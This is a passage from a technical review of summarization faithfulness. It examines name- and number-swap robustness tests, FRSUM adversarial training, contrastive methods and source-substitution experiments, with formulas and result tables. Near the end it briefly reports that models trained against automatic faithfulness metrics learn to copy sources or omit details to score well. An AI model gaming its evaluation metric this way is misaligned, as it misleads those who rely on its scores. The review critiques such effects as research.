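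Subtracting this control from the first row shows how much faithfulness itself matters, but only roughly, because better summarizers probably wrote more of the faithful alternatives. The difference is 26 points for PMI per token and 24 for plain log-likelihood, so log-likelihood responds to faithfulness almost as strongly as PMI does. Its 48.6 percent is close to chance mainly because the machine-written summaries get higher log-likelihoods for reasons other than faithfulness. On CNN/DM, the difference is less than two points in either direction for all four scores.

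Dividing a summary's score by its length has opposite effects on log-likelihood and PMI. On XSum, it lowers BLOOM's result from 48.6 to 32.1 percent with log-likelihood but raises the result from 59.3 to 72.4 percent with PMI. This would happen if the verified summaries were usually shorter, because a shorter summary loses less total log-likelihood but also has fewer tokens to add to its total PMI.

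PMI can't correct for copying. A copied sentence is likely given the article and unlikely without it, so its PMI is high.

The attack compares the plain probabilities of names one token at a time. This limits the effect of a name's length, but nothing adjusts for how common the name is. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) gives an example in which BART had to fill in the first name of a footballer called Anderson. Given only the first sentence, its top guesses were Paul, Mark, Tom, James and Ryan. Given the whole article, they were Craig, Gary, Kier, Steven and Anderson. His first name was Steven, but BART's summary gave it as Gary.

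A corrected attack could take each name's log-probability with the article and subtract its log-probability after the same prefix without the article. Suppose the ferry article also mentions London, where the company has its office. After "A ferry ran aground outside", the model gives "London" a probability of 0.30 and "Kelby" 0.25. Without the article, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.00001. London scores higher before the correction, but Kelby scores higher after it, because the article makes Kelby 25,000 times more likely and London only six times more likely.

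Even so, a program that always picks the most likely token would write "London". Plain probability therefore predicts what the model will write better than PMI does, although PMI better measures how much the article affects a name's probability. A high PMI also doesn't show that the article supports the name in that position, because the article makes "Colin Wragg" much more likely too, including in places where he doesn't belong.

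### Reference summaries that the article does not support

Tam and colleagues needed faithful reference summaries, and XSum had few. About 90 percent of their verified XSum summaries had been edited, compared with 30 percent for CNN/DM. Most edits removed or changed details that the article did not contain. One XSum reference described a five-year-old girl in a crashed car with her dead father, and the corrected version mentioned only a girl in a crashed car. In another, "the country's highest mountain" became "a mountain", because the annotators allowed common sense but no outside knowledge.

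Names and numbers account for many of these problems. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined 500 XSum reference summaries and found that 35.9 percent contained names that were not in the article and 18.2 percent contained numbers that were not in it. *SummVis* (2021) shows a CNN/DM reference summary that names Timothy Winslow, who does not appear in the article. When a summarizer invented the name "David", a common metric rated that name closer to the reference than the accurate word "man".

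The "correct" span in the attack may therefore be absent from the document. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that XSum's references contain many out-of-article errors, but they describe no step that removes unsupported spans. This makes their success rates hard to interpret. If only 40 percent of the names in the attack appear in the articles, the share that Xiao and Carenini found for XSum's references, PEGASUS's rate of 20.0 percent combines two unknown rates:

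20.0 = 0.4 × (rate for names in the article) + 0.6 × (rate for names not in the article).

The rate for names in the article, which is the one that matters for faithfulness, could be anything from 0 to 50 percent.

Training on faulty references may also affect which summaries a model scores highly. BLOOM gave the corrected version of an XSum reference a higher PMI per token than the original in 84.9 percent of pairs. T0, whose training included XSum, did so in only 29.6 percent. Tam and colleagues suggest that XSum's faulty references may also explain why models trained on them did worse on the main benchmark. All five systems in the attack learned from references of this kind, and the attack treats more of them as correct.

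A simple remedy is to test only names and numbers that the article contains. Chen and colleagues applied a similar filter when they trained a program to correct summaries, keeping only reference summaries whose names all appeared in the article. But requiring a word match would also exclude valid inferences. In one of their examples, a summary correctly said that police had arrested three fugitives, although the article never used the word "three". The program changed it to "two". It also changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87 to 39, because it could choose only numbers from the article, which didn't include 87.

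### Reference prefixes and free writing

The attack tests each name after words that a journalist wrote. In ordinary use, the chance of a wrong name depends on all the openings that the model might write:

P(wrong name) = Σ *p*(opening | document) × *p*(wrong name | opening, document).

The attack examines one opening for each name and ignores how likely the model is to write that opening. Suppose that, after "Captain", a model gives the correct name, "Joan Petrie", a probability of 0.6 and "Colin Wragg" 0.2, so it withstands the attack. When it writes freely, however, it begins with "Captain" only 10 percent of the time. Otherwise it begins with "Harbour master", and then wrongly writes "Joan Petrie" with a probability of 0.4. It would name the wrong person in 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 38 percent, of its summaries. Conversely, a model can fail the attack after an opening that it would almost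 never write.

Faulty references make this worse because the prefix may contain facts the article doesn't support. If the prefix already mentions the girl's dead father, a model that relies on the article has no basis for predicting what comes next.

Tam and colleagues found a related problem when they had the seven XSum summarizers score their own and one another's unfaithful summaries against the verified references. The summarizers generally did worst on their own errors. This is expected because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability, but it means that testing a model on errors from another source can make it look more reliable than it is.

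### Swapped names and real errors

The attack replaces a correct name with another from the article, but summarizers often make other kinds of errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined 100 XSum summaries by BART and found that 60 percent of its errors added content from outside the article. On CNN/DM, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The system had dropped the words that connected the facts, not mistaken one place for another.

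Goyal and Durrett trained classifiers on artificial errors, including swapped names and numbers. The classifiers were over 90 percent accurate on new artificial errors, but only 72 to 77 percent accurate on real CNN/DM summaries. On XSum, they scored 51 to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Training on 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels raised the best result to 78.7 percent, so the artificial training data was a large part of the reason for the low scores.

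The Factual Inconsistency Benchmark gives a more direct reason to doubt tests that use artificial errors, since errors that make poor training data could still make a good test. Tam and colleagues also tried artificial edits made with FactCC's rules, which swap names, dates, numbers or pronouns, or negate a verb. Of the 23 models, the four whose training included XSum and CNN/DM were the best at rejecting these edits and the worst at rejecting real errors when scored by PMI per token. T0 came first on the edits, with 89.8 percent, and last on the real errors, with 46.6 percent.

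The published scores on artificial edits and real errors have a correlation of −0.77 across all 23 models, and −0.03 without those four. Doing well on artificial edits therefore didn't predict doing well on real errors. The four models also lead when only name swaps or only number swaps are counted, so the negated verbs don't explain the result.

This is a reason not to use the attack to compare systems trained on summarization datasets with general language models. It doesn't overturn the ranking of the five systems tested, which were all trained to summarize the same datasets.

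The artificial edits may also be too easy. BLOOM rejected 98.5 percent of them by plain log-likelihood, compared with 48.6 percent of the real errors. Tam and colleagues suspect that the edits often produce awkward sentences, which have a low likelihood whether or not they are faithful. The attack is harder in one respect, because the correct name has to score higher than every competing name in the article, while each artificial edit offers only one alternative.

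### Advantages of a controlled contest

Two whole summaries can differ in length, style and choice of facts, so it is hard to tell why one scores higher. The attack avoids some of this problem by comparing candidates that follow the same words and the same article, which isolates the choice of one name or number. The remaining influences on the probabilities are mostly how common each name is and whether the reference is right. Researchers could address the first by reporting PMI alongside plain probability, and the second by leaving out spans the article doesn't support.

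The attack also needs no judge, so disagreements between annotators and mistakes by automatic judges don't affect the result. These are good reasons to use it to study how a model chooses between names, even if that choice is only a small part of writing a faithful summary.

### Likelihood tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to separate faithfulness from fluency and wording. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into summaries, then used perplexity to check that the results still read naturally. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. The paper calculated it without the source document, so it reflects the same general likelihood that PMI subtracts.

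*Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a small test based on 20 Wikinews paragraphs. The test's unfaithful summaries keep the original sentence structure but replace some words with wrong ones, either irrelevant or plausible in context. The test was meant to show whether models could pick out faithful summaries regardless of wording and structure.

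More recently, *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses PMI during generation to counter the bias towards common tokens, by subtracting the log-probability that each token has without the local context. *PromptNCE* (2026) examines whether language models can estimate PMI from prompts alone. If their estimates are accurate, researchers could apply such corrections to models whose token probabilities are not available.

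*Emergent Unfaithfulness* directly tests whether a model gives faithful summaries a higher likelihood. The researchers sampled summaries from the final version of OLMo-3 7B and sorted them into faithful and unfaithful. They used PMI per token to score the same summaries with versions of the model saved at different stages of training. At every stage, the faithful summary scored higher than the unfaithful one in more than half of the comparisons.

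On safety-related documents, however, this preference fell sharply after direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The summaries the model wrote freely also became less faithful at that stage, so the likelihoods and the output changed in the same direction. Because one model wrote all the summaries, the comparison avoids the difference between human and machine writing that complicates the 2022 benchmark. Unlike the attack, however, it requires someone or something to judge first which summaries are faithful.

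## Does training a model to resist the attack make its summaries more faithful?

Wu and colleagues tested whether robustness to the attack makes a model more faithful by making a model more robust, with a training method they call FRSUM, and checking whether it then made fewer errors. This is a better test than a correlation across five systems, which can't show causation because the systems also differ in size, design and pre-training. Annotators found fewer wrong names and numbers in T5's summaries after the training, but the experiment gives little evidence that the added robustness caused the improvement.

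### How FRSUM works

Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the reference summary. For a summary *y* of *m* tokens, it minimizes the loss

*L*₁ = −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, document).

This loss depends only on the probabilities of the reference's tokens, so it is the same whether the most likely alternative is another name from the article or a harmless phrase. FRSUM adds a penalty that depends on the alternatives.

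The attack success rate itself can't serve as the penalty. It counts successes, so a tiny change in the network usually leaves it where it was and gives the training no direction to follow. Wu and colleagues use the gap in log-probability instead. With *P*ₜ(*s*) again standing for the probability of the first *t* tokens of the correct span *s*, the gap for a rival *r* is

*g*ₜ(*r*) = max(log *P*ₜ(*r*) − log *P*ₜ(*s*) + γ, 0),

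and the penalty for a span of *n* tokens is the average, over its steps, of the largest gap:

*L*₂ = (1/*n*) × Σ max over all *r* of *g*ₜ(*r*).

The margin γ makes the training continue after the correct span has taken the lead. Suppose γ is 0.05 and, after "ran aground with", the model gives 14 a probability of 0.25 and 62 only 0.20. The penalty is log(0.25/0.20) + 0.05, or about 0.27. If training moves the two numbers to 0.205 and 0.21, the attack fails, but a penalty of about 0.03 remains. It disappears once 62 is about 5 percent more likely than 14. (The paper's appendix gives the value 0.05 for a symbol that none of its equations use, which is probably the margin.)

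Logarithms also change which failures matter most. The attack's shortfall is a difference in probability, so a rival at 0.02 against a correct name at 0.01 produces a shortfall of only 0.01. The penalty depends only on the ratio, so it is the same in that case as for a rival at 0.60 against a correct name at 0.30.

The second part of FRSUM makes the contest harder. The encoder turns the article into a list of vectors, *h*, one for each token. FRSUM works out which small change to these vectors would most reduce the probability of the correct span, and makes that change before it computes the penalty. If *l* is the negative log-probability of the correct span, the changed vectors are

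*h*′ = *h* + τ × ∇*l* / ‖∇*l*‖,

where ∇*l* is the gradient of *l* with respect to *h*, and dividing by its length leaves only the direction. The words of the article stay the same. If 62 leads 14 by 0.30 to 0.20 before the change but trails by 0.22 to 0.24 after it, the model incurs a penalty that it would otherwise have escaped, so it has to learn to keep the correct number ahead by a safer distance.

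The full loss is *L*₁ + 0.3 × *L*₂, with *L*₂ computed from the changed vectors. The step size τ starts at zero and grows by 0.1 with each pass through the training data, up to 0.5. For each summary, the program picks one name or number at random and compares it with at most ten rivals. Wu and colleagues found that more rivals worked better, but they only had enough memory for ten.

### Attack rates and automatic scores

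FRSUM lowered the attack success rate for all four systems that Wu and colleagues trained with it. The figures are percentages.

| System | XSum, before | XSum, after | CNN/DM, before | CNN/DM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.1 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| BERTSum | 40.1 | 38.5 | 33.4 | 31.0 |
| T5 | 37.3 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 36.4 |
| BART | 26.7 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.5 |

These changes are small for a method that trains on a near copy of the test. On XSum, FRSUM moved T5 by 1.6 points, while plain T5 and plain BART are 10.6 points apart. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the effects of a slight increase in robustness, but very little about those of a large one.

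The automatic metrics mostly indicate that the summaries improved. FactCC and SummaC scores rose for every system on both datasets, and ten of these 16 increases were statistically significant. However, the paper gives two different starting values for one of the scores, which rose from one value but fell from the other. T5's SummaC score rose by only 0.06 on CNN/DM and 0.15 on XSum.

It is hard to tell how far such increases reflect more faithful summaries. Cao and Wang chose among BART's candidate summaries by their FactCC scores. On XSum this raised the average score from 23.9 to 38.5, a far larger increase than FRSUM produced for any system. When they read the results, they found that the procedure could favour summaries with peculiar words that FactCC scored highly. Their human judges still rated 24 percent of the chosen XSum summaries as more factual than BART's usual output and 5 percent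 as less factual, but on CNN/DM they rated nearly 95 percent as ties.

Wu and colleagues also trained T5 with each half of FRSUM alone. On XSum, the attack rate fell to 36.2 percent with only the penalty and to 36.3 percent with only the changed vectors, compared with 35.7 percent for both together. On CNN/DM, the figures were 37.2, 37.0 and 36.4 percent. They conclude that the two parts can work separately. The attack rates support this, but on CNN/DM either part alone left T5 with a lower FactCC score than before. The version without the penalty resisted the attack about as well as the version trained on rival names, even though its own training included none.

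### Errors counted by hand

For the human evaluation, two annotators counted the errors in T5's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. The comparison included two older methods. CLIFF, by Cao and Wang, trains a model to separate correct summaries from corrupted ones. ContrastSel, by Chen and colleagues, is the program described earlier that swaps names and numbers in a finished summary.

| Dataset and method | Entity and circumstance | Out-of-article | Predicate and other | Total |
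|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, plain T5 | 51.5 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 103.5 |
| XSum, CLIFF | 45.0 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 97.0 |
| XSum, ContrastSel | 45.5 | 40.0 | 11.0 | 96.5 |
| XSum, FRSUM | 41.0 | 35.5 | 16.0 | 92.5 |
| CNN/DM, plain T5 | 27.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| CNN/DM, CLIFF | 18.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| CNN/DM, ContrastSel | 22.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| CNN/DM, FRSUM | 14.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 17.5 |

Entity and circumstance errors, the kinds FRSUM targets, fell by 49 percent on CNN/DM. For XSum, the paper reports a drop of 17.5 percent in its introduction and 18.4 percent beside its results, but its printed totals, 51.5 before FRSUM and 41.0 after, give 20.4 percent. The discrepancy probably comes from the count of entity errors after FRSUM, printed as 20.3. That count is an average of two whole numbers, so it can't end in .3, and 18.5 would make both printed totals add up. The drop was therefore most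 likely 20.4 percent.

On both datasets, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer entity and circumstance errors, as expected from training against attacks on names and numbers. The other error types hardly changed. Annotators also ranked FRSUM's summaries first for informativeness slightly more often than plain T5's, which suggests that FRSUM didn't reduce errors by leaving information out.

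But 100 articles is a small sample. If errors occur independently, the difference between two counts has a standard error of roughly the square root of their sum. On XSum, the reduction is 10.5 errors with a margin of 19 either way, so it could easily be chance. On CNN/DM, it is 13.5 with a margin of 13. The true margins may be narrower because all the methods summarized the same articles, but calculating them would require the counts for each article. FRSUM's lead over CLIFF is only four errors on each dataset, which means very little.

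The published examples also raise a doubt about how errors were counted. For the article about the cat that was shot three times, plain T5 wrote that the cat was shot twice in the leg. The FRSUM summary says it was shot three times "in a crossfire", and Wu and colleagues mark no error, although the article mentions crossfire only because the owner feared that children might have been hit. In the article on Olympic riding, Michael Jung won on a horse called Sam after another horse, Fischertakinou, caught an infection. The FRSUM summary gives the gold medal to South Africa and describes the sick horse as a Greek athlete named Georgios Fischertakinou. Wu and colleagues mark one type of error in this summary and two in plain T5's, so the FRSUM summary counts as an improvement.

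Wu and colleagues also do not report hiding which method wrote each summary. Cao and Wang shuffled the summaries and removed the system names in their own evaluation.

### Was it the robustness?

If greater robustness caused the improvement, errors should fall more where robustness increases more. But T5's attack rate fell slightly more on XSum than on CNN/DM (1.6 points versus 1.1), while its target errors fell much less (20 percent versus 49). These results don't support the explanation, though two datasets with such wide margins of error can't refute it either.

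The improvement is also larger than the attack results predict. Given T5's lower attack rates, the lines fitted earlier to the five systems predict about two fewer unfaithful summaries per hundred on XSum and three on CNN/DM. The annotators found 11 and 12.5 fewer errors per hundred summaries. Errors and unfaithful summaries are different units, but plain T5 made only about 1.1 to 1.3 errors per unfaithful summary, so this explains little of the gap. Either FRSUM helps in ways that the attack doesn't measure, or the sample makes it look more effective than it is.

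ContrastSel shows that errors can fall with no change in robustness at all. Wu and colleagues don't report attack rates for ContrastSel or CLIFF. But ContrastSel works on the summarizer's output and leaves its probabilities alone, so an attack on the underlying T5 would succeed exactly as often as before. Target errors still fell by 6 on XSum and 5.5 on CNN/DM. (Its out-of-article errors rose from 35 to 40 on XSum, although removing such errors is its purpose. Among 95 summaries that it had changed, Chen and colleagues found that the share with unsupported additions fell from 71.7 to 9.2 percent, while the share that misused details from the article rose from 1.7 to 29.1 percent. The discrepancy is another sign of how noisy these counts are, or of a different implementation.)

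CLIFF does change the model, and its attack rate would be well worth knowing. It compares whole summaries through the vectors that the network produces for them. Let *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ be the average vectors for a reference summary and a paraphrase of it. The loss is

−log [exp(sim(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)) / Σ exp(sim(*h*ᵢ, *h*ₖ))],

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the sum covers every other summary in the comparison, correct or corrupted. The loss falls as the correct versions move together and the corrupted ones move away. Cao and Wang made corrupted versions in several ways. One was to swap a name for another of the same type from the article, so that an owl found in Flintshire was found in Bettisfield. Wu and colleagues used this version.

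Cao and Wang also ran a control that FRSUM lacks. As bad examples, they replaced corrupted summaries with summaries of unrelated articles, which don't train a model to tell one name from another. On CNN/DM, judges rated 20.7 percent of the trained model's summaries as more factual than plain BART's and 2.3 percent as less factual. When the bad examples were BART's own low-confidence summaries, which contain realistic errors, the figures were 20.0 and 2.3 percent. On XSum, the low-confidence summaries helped more, with 31.3 percent rated more factual, compared with 21.7 percent for the unrelated ones. So on CNN/DM, where FRSUM had its larger success, this kind of training seems to help whatever the bad examples are. FRSUM might do as well there with rivals from another article.

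Extra training could also account for part of the gain. Wu and colleagues applied FRSUM to models that had nearly finished their ordinary training, and they report no comparison model trained for the same extra time with the ordinary loss. The Transformer's ROUGE-L score on CNN/DM rose by two points with FRSUM, which looks more like the effect of further training on an undertrained model than of greater accuracy with names.

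Any gain in faithfulness could also come from more copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, point out that a summarizer can become more faithful just by copying more from the article. They compared several methods with a control that copied to the same degree, and the methods did not consistently beat it. In one of the CNN/DM examples from Wu and colleagues, the FRSUM summary opens with the article's first sentence, word for word, where plain T5 had written its own. This is only one example, and their paper does not count copied phrases before and after training, which would show whether copying increased. More copying does not guarantee more faithfulness, though. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, a 2023 study of long scientific summaries, found that training with heavily copied good examples and reworded bad ones improved faithfulness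 scores no more than average.

The attack does well in one comparison, between the three training methods and plain T5. ROUGE-L fails there, although it tracks human judgments almost perfectly across systems. Each method was tested on two datasets, and total errors fell in all six cases, but ROUGE-L also fell in five. On CNN/DM, FactCC and SummaC also scored CLIFF and ContrastSel below plain T5, although annotators had counted a third fewer errors for CLIFF and a quarter fewer for ContrastSel. The attack rate moved in the right direction both times Wu and colleagues measured it, but this is weaker evidence because FRSUM was trained to lower that rate.

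### Learning from unsupported references

Out-of-article errors didn't fall, and Wu and colleagues explain that FRSUM is "not designed to overcome such noise" in XSum's references. FRSUM may even train the model to add unsupported names while training it not to mix up supported ones. When the reference contains a name that the article lacks, the penalty pushes the model to rank that name above every name in the article. This is probably the usual case for names on XSum, since Xiao and Carenini found most of them missing from the articles. Excluding unsupported spans from training, as suggested earlier for the attack, would show whether the method can do better.

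Training a model on reference summaries can make its own summaries less faithful. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians counted unsupported and contradicted statements in summaries of hospital notes, without knowing which model had written them. Llama 3.1 8B made 29 such errors with prompting alone and 57 after training on summaries written by clinicians.

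The researchers then used an automatic detector to flag doubtful statements, had the model revise them, and trained it to prefer the revised summary to the original, which reduced errors to 15. The detector behind the best result links medical terms in the summary to terms in the source, so it can flag conditions that don't appear in the notes. Unsupported conditions fell from eight to three, but contradictions of the notes stayed at eight. FRSUM reduced mix-ups within the article but not additions, so in both cases the training mainly reduced the kind of error it could represent.

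### Training on a model's real errors

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, the 2025 study that measured Llama's error rates on the two news datasets, uses neither the references nor the artificial swaps. Four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the words that the source didn't support, producing 111,897 training summaries. In one dialogue, Robert asks Pam to text him the address of a balloon shop, but in the summary Robert provides it. Comparing names could easily miss this error, because every name in the sentence appears in the dialogue and only who does what is wrong.

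The study compares three ways of using the marked words. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss for them, so training lowers their probability. Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss for each marked word, where *p* is the word's probability. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds part of the first copy's weight change to the original weights and subtracts part of the second's.

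The baseline learned only from the faithful summaries, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the bad examples. The scores come from G-Eval, in which GPT-4o rates each summary's consistency with the source on a five-point scale.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CNN/DM | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
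| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CNN/DM | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for all four models on all three datasets. Gradient ascent worked only when the bad examples had a weight of about 1 percent, and higher weights could destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because gradient ascent's reversed loss keeps falling without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training can always lower it further, while the unlikelihood loss approaches zero and the pressure to reduce *p* eases.

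Limiting the penalty to the wrong words also seems to matter. Cao and Wang had tried unlikelihood training on summaries with swapped names, penalizing every token, including the correct ones. On both datasets, BART trained this way scored lower than BART with ordinary training on QuestEval, a metric based on questions and answers. FRSUM avoids penalizing the correct words by comparing only the name or number.

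However, no person judged the summaries in the 2025 study. GPT-4o marked the errors and then graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning what GPT-4o counts as an error. A separate metric, AlignScore, also improved with unlikelihood training, while BARTScore often got worse. The researchers took BARTScore's decline as a reason to doubt that token probabilities are related to faithfulness at all, which would undermine the attack. But BARTScore is based on the probability that a separate BART model assigns to the source given the summary, so its decline is weak evidence about the summarizer's own probabilities.

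In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) avoid relying on a single metric. They have a model write two similar summaries and train on the pair only if two different metrics agree on which is more faithful. This raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 86.6 but lowered its ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 33.9. When only one metric was used to judge the pairs, some of the newer models got worse. Again, there was no human count of errors. ChatGPT, comparing overall quality, preferred the retrained BART to the original in only 51.4 percent of cases, and its explanations suggested that the retrained models were leaving out details to avoid mistakes.

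Training against any automatic measure carries this risk. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models rewarded for faithfulness in long answers learn to copy their sources, and that the common defences only move the problem elsewhere. A lower attack rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness after FRSUM training, because the model has been trained on the kind of attack used to test it. A fairer check would use contests that the training never included, such as rivals of a different kind or prefixes that the model wrote itself, and have people count the errors without knowing which model made them.

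## What happens when the source document itself is changed?

Source substitution, which can reveal when a model relies on its training instead of the article, began in question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question, wherever it occurred in a passage, with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

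They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, then counted how often it gave the old answer and the new one after the change:

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers).

The ratio rose from under 15 percent for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion, both on questions from the training data and on new questions with familiar answers. It also rose when the training passages often lacked the answer, since a model then has to learn to answer without them. XSum may affect summarizers in a similar way, because its reference summaries contain many names that the articles lack.

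Adding altered passages to the training data almost removed the problem. On new questions with familiar answers, the ratio fell from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. Accuracy also rose by 7.1 points on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers. Researchers still build training data this way, as in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for models that answer from retrieved documents.

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied the method to summarization. They replaced each person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with one associated with another country, but left the stated nationality unchanged. In one biography, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a former athlete from France who had won the French 100-metre title five times, but BART generated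 a summary in which he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

BART trained on XSum gave the nationality that the new name suggested in 27.1 percent of summaries with Asian names, 13.1 percent with European names, 3.7 percent with African names and 2.8 percent with names from the Americas. PEGASUS made this mistake in only 4.6 percent of cases with Asian names, but it also copied much longer stretches of the biographies, about 8.5 tokens at a time compared with two for BART.

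To find out where the errors came from, Ladhak and colleagues had the pre-trained models fill in the missing country in sentences like "[Name] is a citizen of …". The more accurately a model predicted a country from its people's names, the more often the summarizer wrongly supplied that nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both systems. Training only a small set of BART's parameters, instead of the whole network, cut the overall error rate from 12.9 to 6.7 percent without making the summaries copy more from the source. *AdvSumm* (2025) used the same biographies to test a method for reducing bias in summaries.

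### Choosing a name and its replacement

Song and colleagues extended source substitution to names of any kind. A name must appear in both the document and the reference summary, and the pre-trained model must favour it before being trained to summarize. They tried two rules for deciding whether the model favours a name.

The first rule tests whether the model can predict the name without the document. The program replaces the document with a single full stop, supplies the prefix, and accepts the name if its first token still has a probability above a threshold. For PEGASUS, the threshold was 0.05 on XSum and 0.5 on CNN/DM. This rule didn't work for BART.

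The second rule first replaces the name in the document. It accepts the example if the old name is much more likely given the original document than the new name is given the altered one. For PEGASUS, the difference had to exceed 0.7 on XSum and 0.75 on CNN/DM.

The new name comes from the training data and belongs to the same category as the old one, such as a place for a place. The program ranks the candidates by how probable their first token is after the original document and prefix. It discards the most likely 2 percent and divides the rest into Top (2 to 25 percent), Middle (25 to 75 percent) and Bottom (75 to 100 percent). Bottom names should conflict most with what the model has learned.

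The program then changes the name throughout the document and the reference. It also changes parts of the name that appear alone, so replacing "Daniel Radcliffe" with "Rupert Grint" turns a later "Radcliffe" into "Grint".

Two scores measure how well a summarizer follows the change. Let *D* be the original document and *D*′ the altered one, and let *e* and *e*′ be the first tokens of the old and new names. The probability drop is

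*M*_CL = p(*e* | *D*, prefix) − p(*e*′ | *D*′, prefix′),

where prefix′ is the prefix after any replacements in it. Suppose a model gives "Joan" a probability of 0.90 after "Captain" in the original ferry item. If the item names Ruth Calder instead and the model gives "Ruth" 0.20, the drop is 0.70.

The second score uses the summaries that the model writes by itself. If *S*(*D*) is its summary of *D*, and *f* is an automatic consistency score, then

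*M*_FC = *f*(*D*, *S*(*D*)) − *f*(*D*′, *S*(*D*′)).

For *f*, Song and colleagues used QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and the document and compares the answers found in each. Lower values of both scores mean greater factual adaptiveness.

Neither score covers numbers, because they are easy to paraphrase. If an article has "1970s" and the reference has "70's", replacing one form leaves the other unchanged, so the reference no longer matches the article. Numbers also depend on one another. Changing 14 to 90 in the ferry item would mean the lifeboats took more people off the ferry than were aboard.

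This leaves out numbers, which are half of what the attack tests, and there are signs that models treat numbers differently from names. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with nonsensical ones of another type, T5 still gave the original answer more often if it was a number or date than if it was a name.

### How far the probability falls

For PEGASUS, the average drop ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 on XSum and from 0.24 to 0.45 on CNN/DM, depending on the selection rule and the group of replacement names. The next table shows the drop for the second rule and the Middle group, after ordinary training and three alternatives. Filtering removes training examples whose reference summaries contain names that the article lacks. CLIFF, described in the previous section, trains a model to separate correct summaries from faulty ones. The last column shows results for CLIFF with altered documents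 added to its training data, equal in number to a tenth of the original set.

| System and dataset | Ordinary training | CLIFF | Filtering | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.132 |
| BART, XSum | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.685 | 0.113 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DM | 0.451 | 0.452 | 0.390 | 0.096 |
| BART, CNN/DM | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.374 | 0.074 |

A drop of 0.734 is large. The old name's probability can be at most 1, so the new name's average probability was at most 0.266, even though the altered article contained the new name.

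However, the second rule keeps only examples on which the pre-trained model already showed a drop of more than 0.7, so the high average after training is partly due to the selection. The first rule avoids this problem, and the drop on XSum was still 0.55 to 0.63. Both rules select hard examples, which Song and colleagues chose to make up about a tenth of the data, so the averages don't describe an ordinary article.

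Choosing examples with one system's pre-trained model also prevents a fair comparison of systems. Song and colleagues tested both PEGASUS and BART on examples chosen with pre-trained PEGASUS and on examples chosen with pre-trained BART. With two datasets and three groups of names, this gives 12 comparisons. In all 12, the system whose pre-trained version was used to choose the examples has the larger drop. The attack avoids this problem by giving every system the same names and numbers.

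Some of the drop may reflect how rare the new names are. On XSum, with the first rule, the drop grew from 0.552 for Top names to 0.631 for Bottom names. A stronger conflict with training would produce this increase, but a model may also give an unusual name a low probability when there is no conflict. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". In at least 15 percent of these cases, T5 gave an answer that matched neither form.

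Training on altered documents reduced the drop by more than four-fifths on XSum. As with FRSUM, the same procedure produced the training and test examples, but the effect carried over to other kinds of replacement. BART trained only on Bottom names had a drop of 0.285 on Top names, compared with 0.762 after ordinary training. After training on altered documents, far more summaries contained the new name and not the old one, which suggests that the smaller drop was not caused by the model becoming less sure of the old name in the original article.

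### Faithfulness on ordinary documents

If factual adaptiveness and faithfulness were closely related, methods that improve one should also improve the other. The next table compares such methods for PEGASUS on XSum, again with the second rule and the Middle group. Lookahead decoding leaves the model unchanged but takes into account how the summary would continue when choosing each token.

| Method | QuestEval, original articles | Fall in QuestEval after substitution |
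|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.94 | 2.43 |
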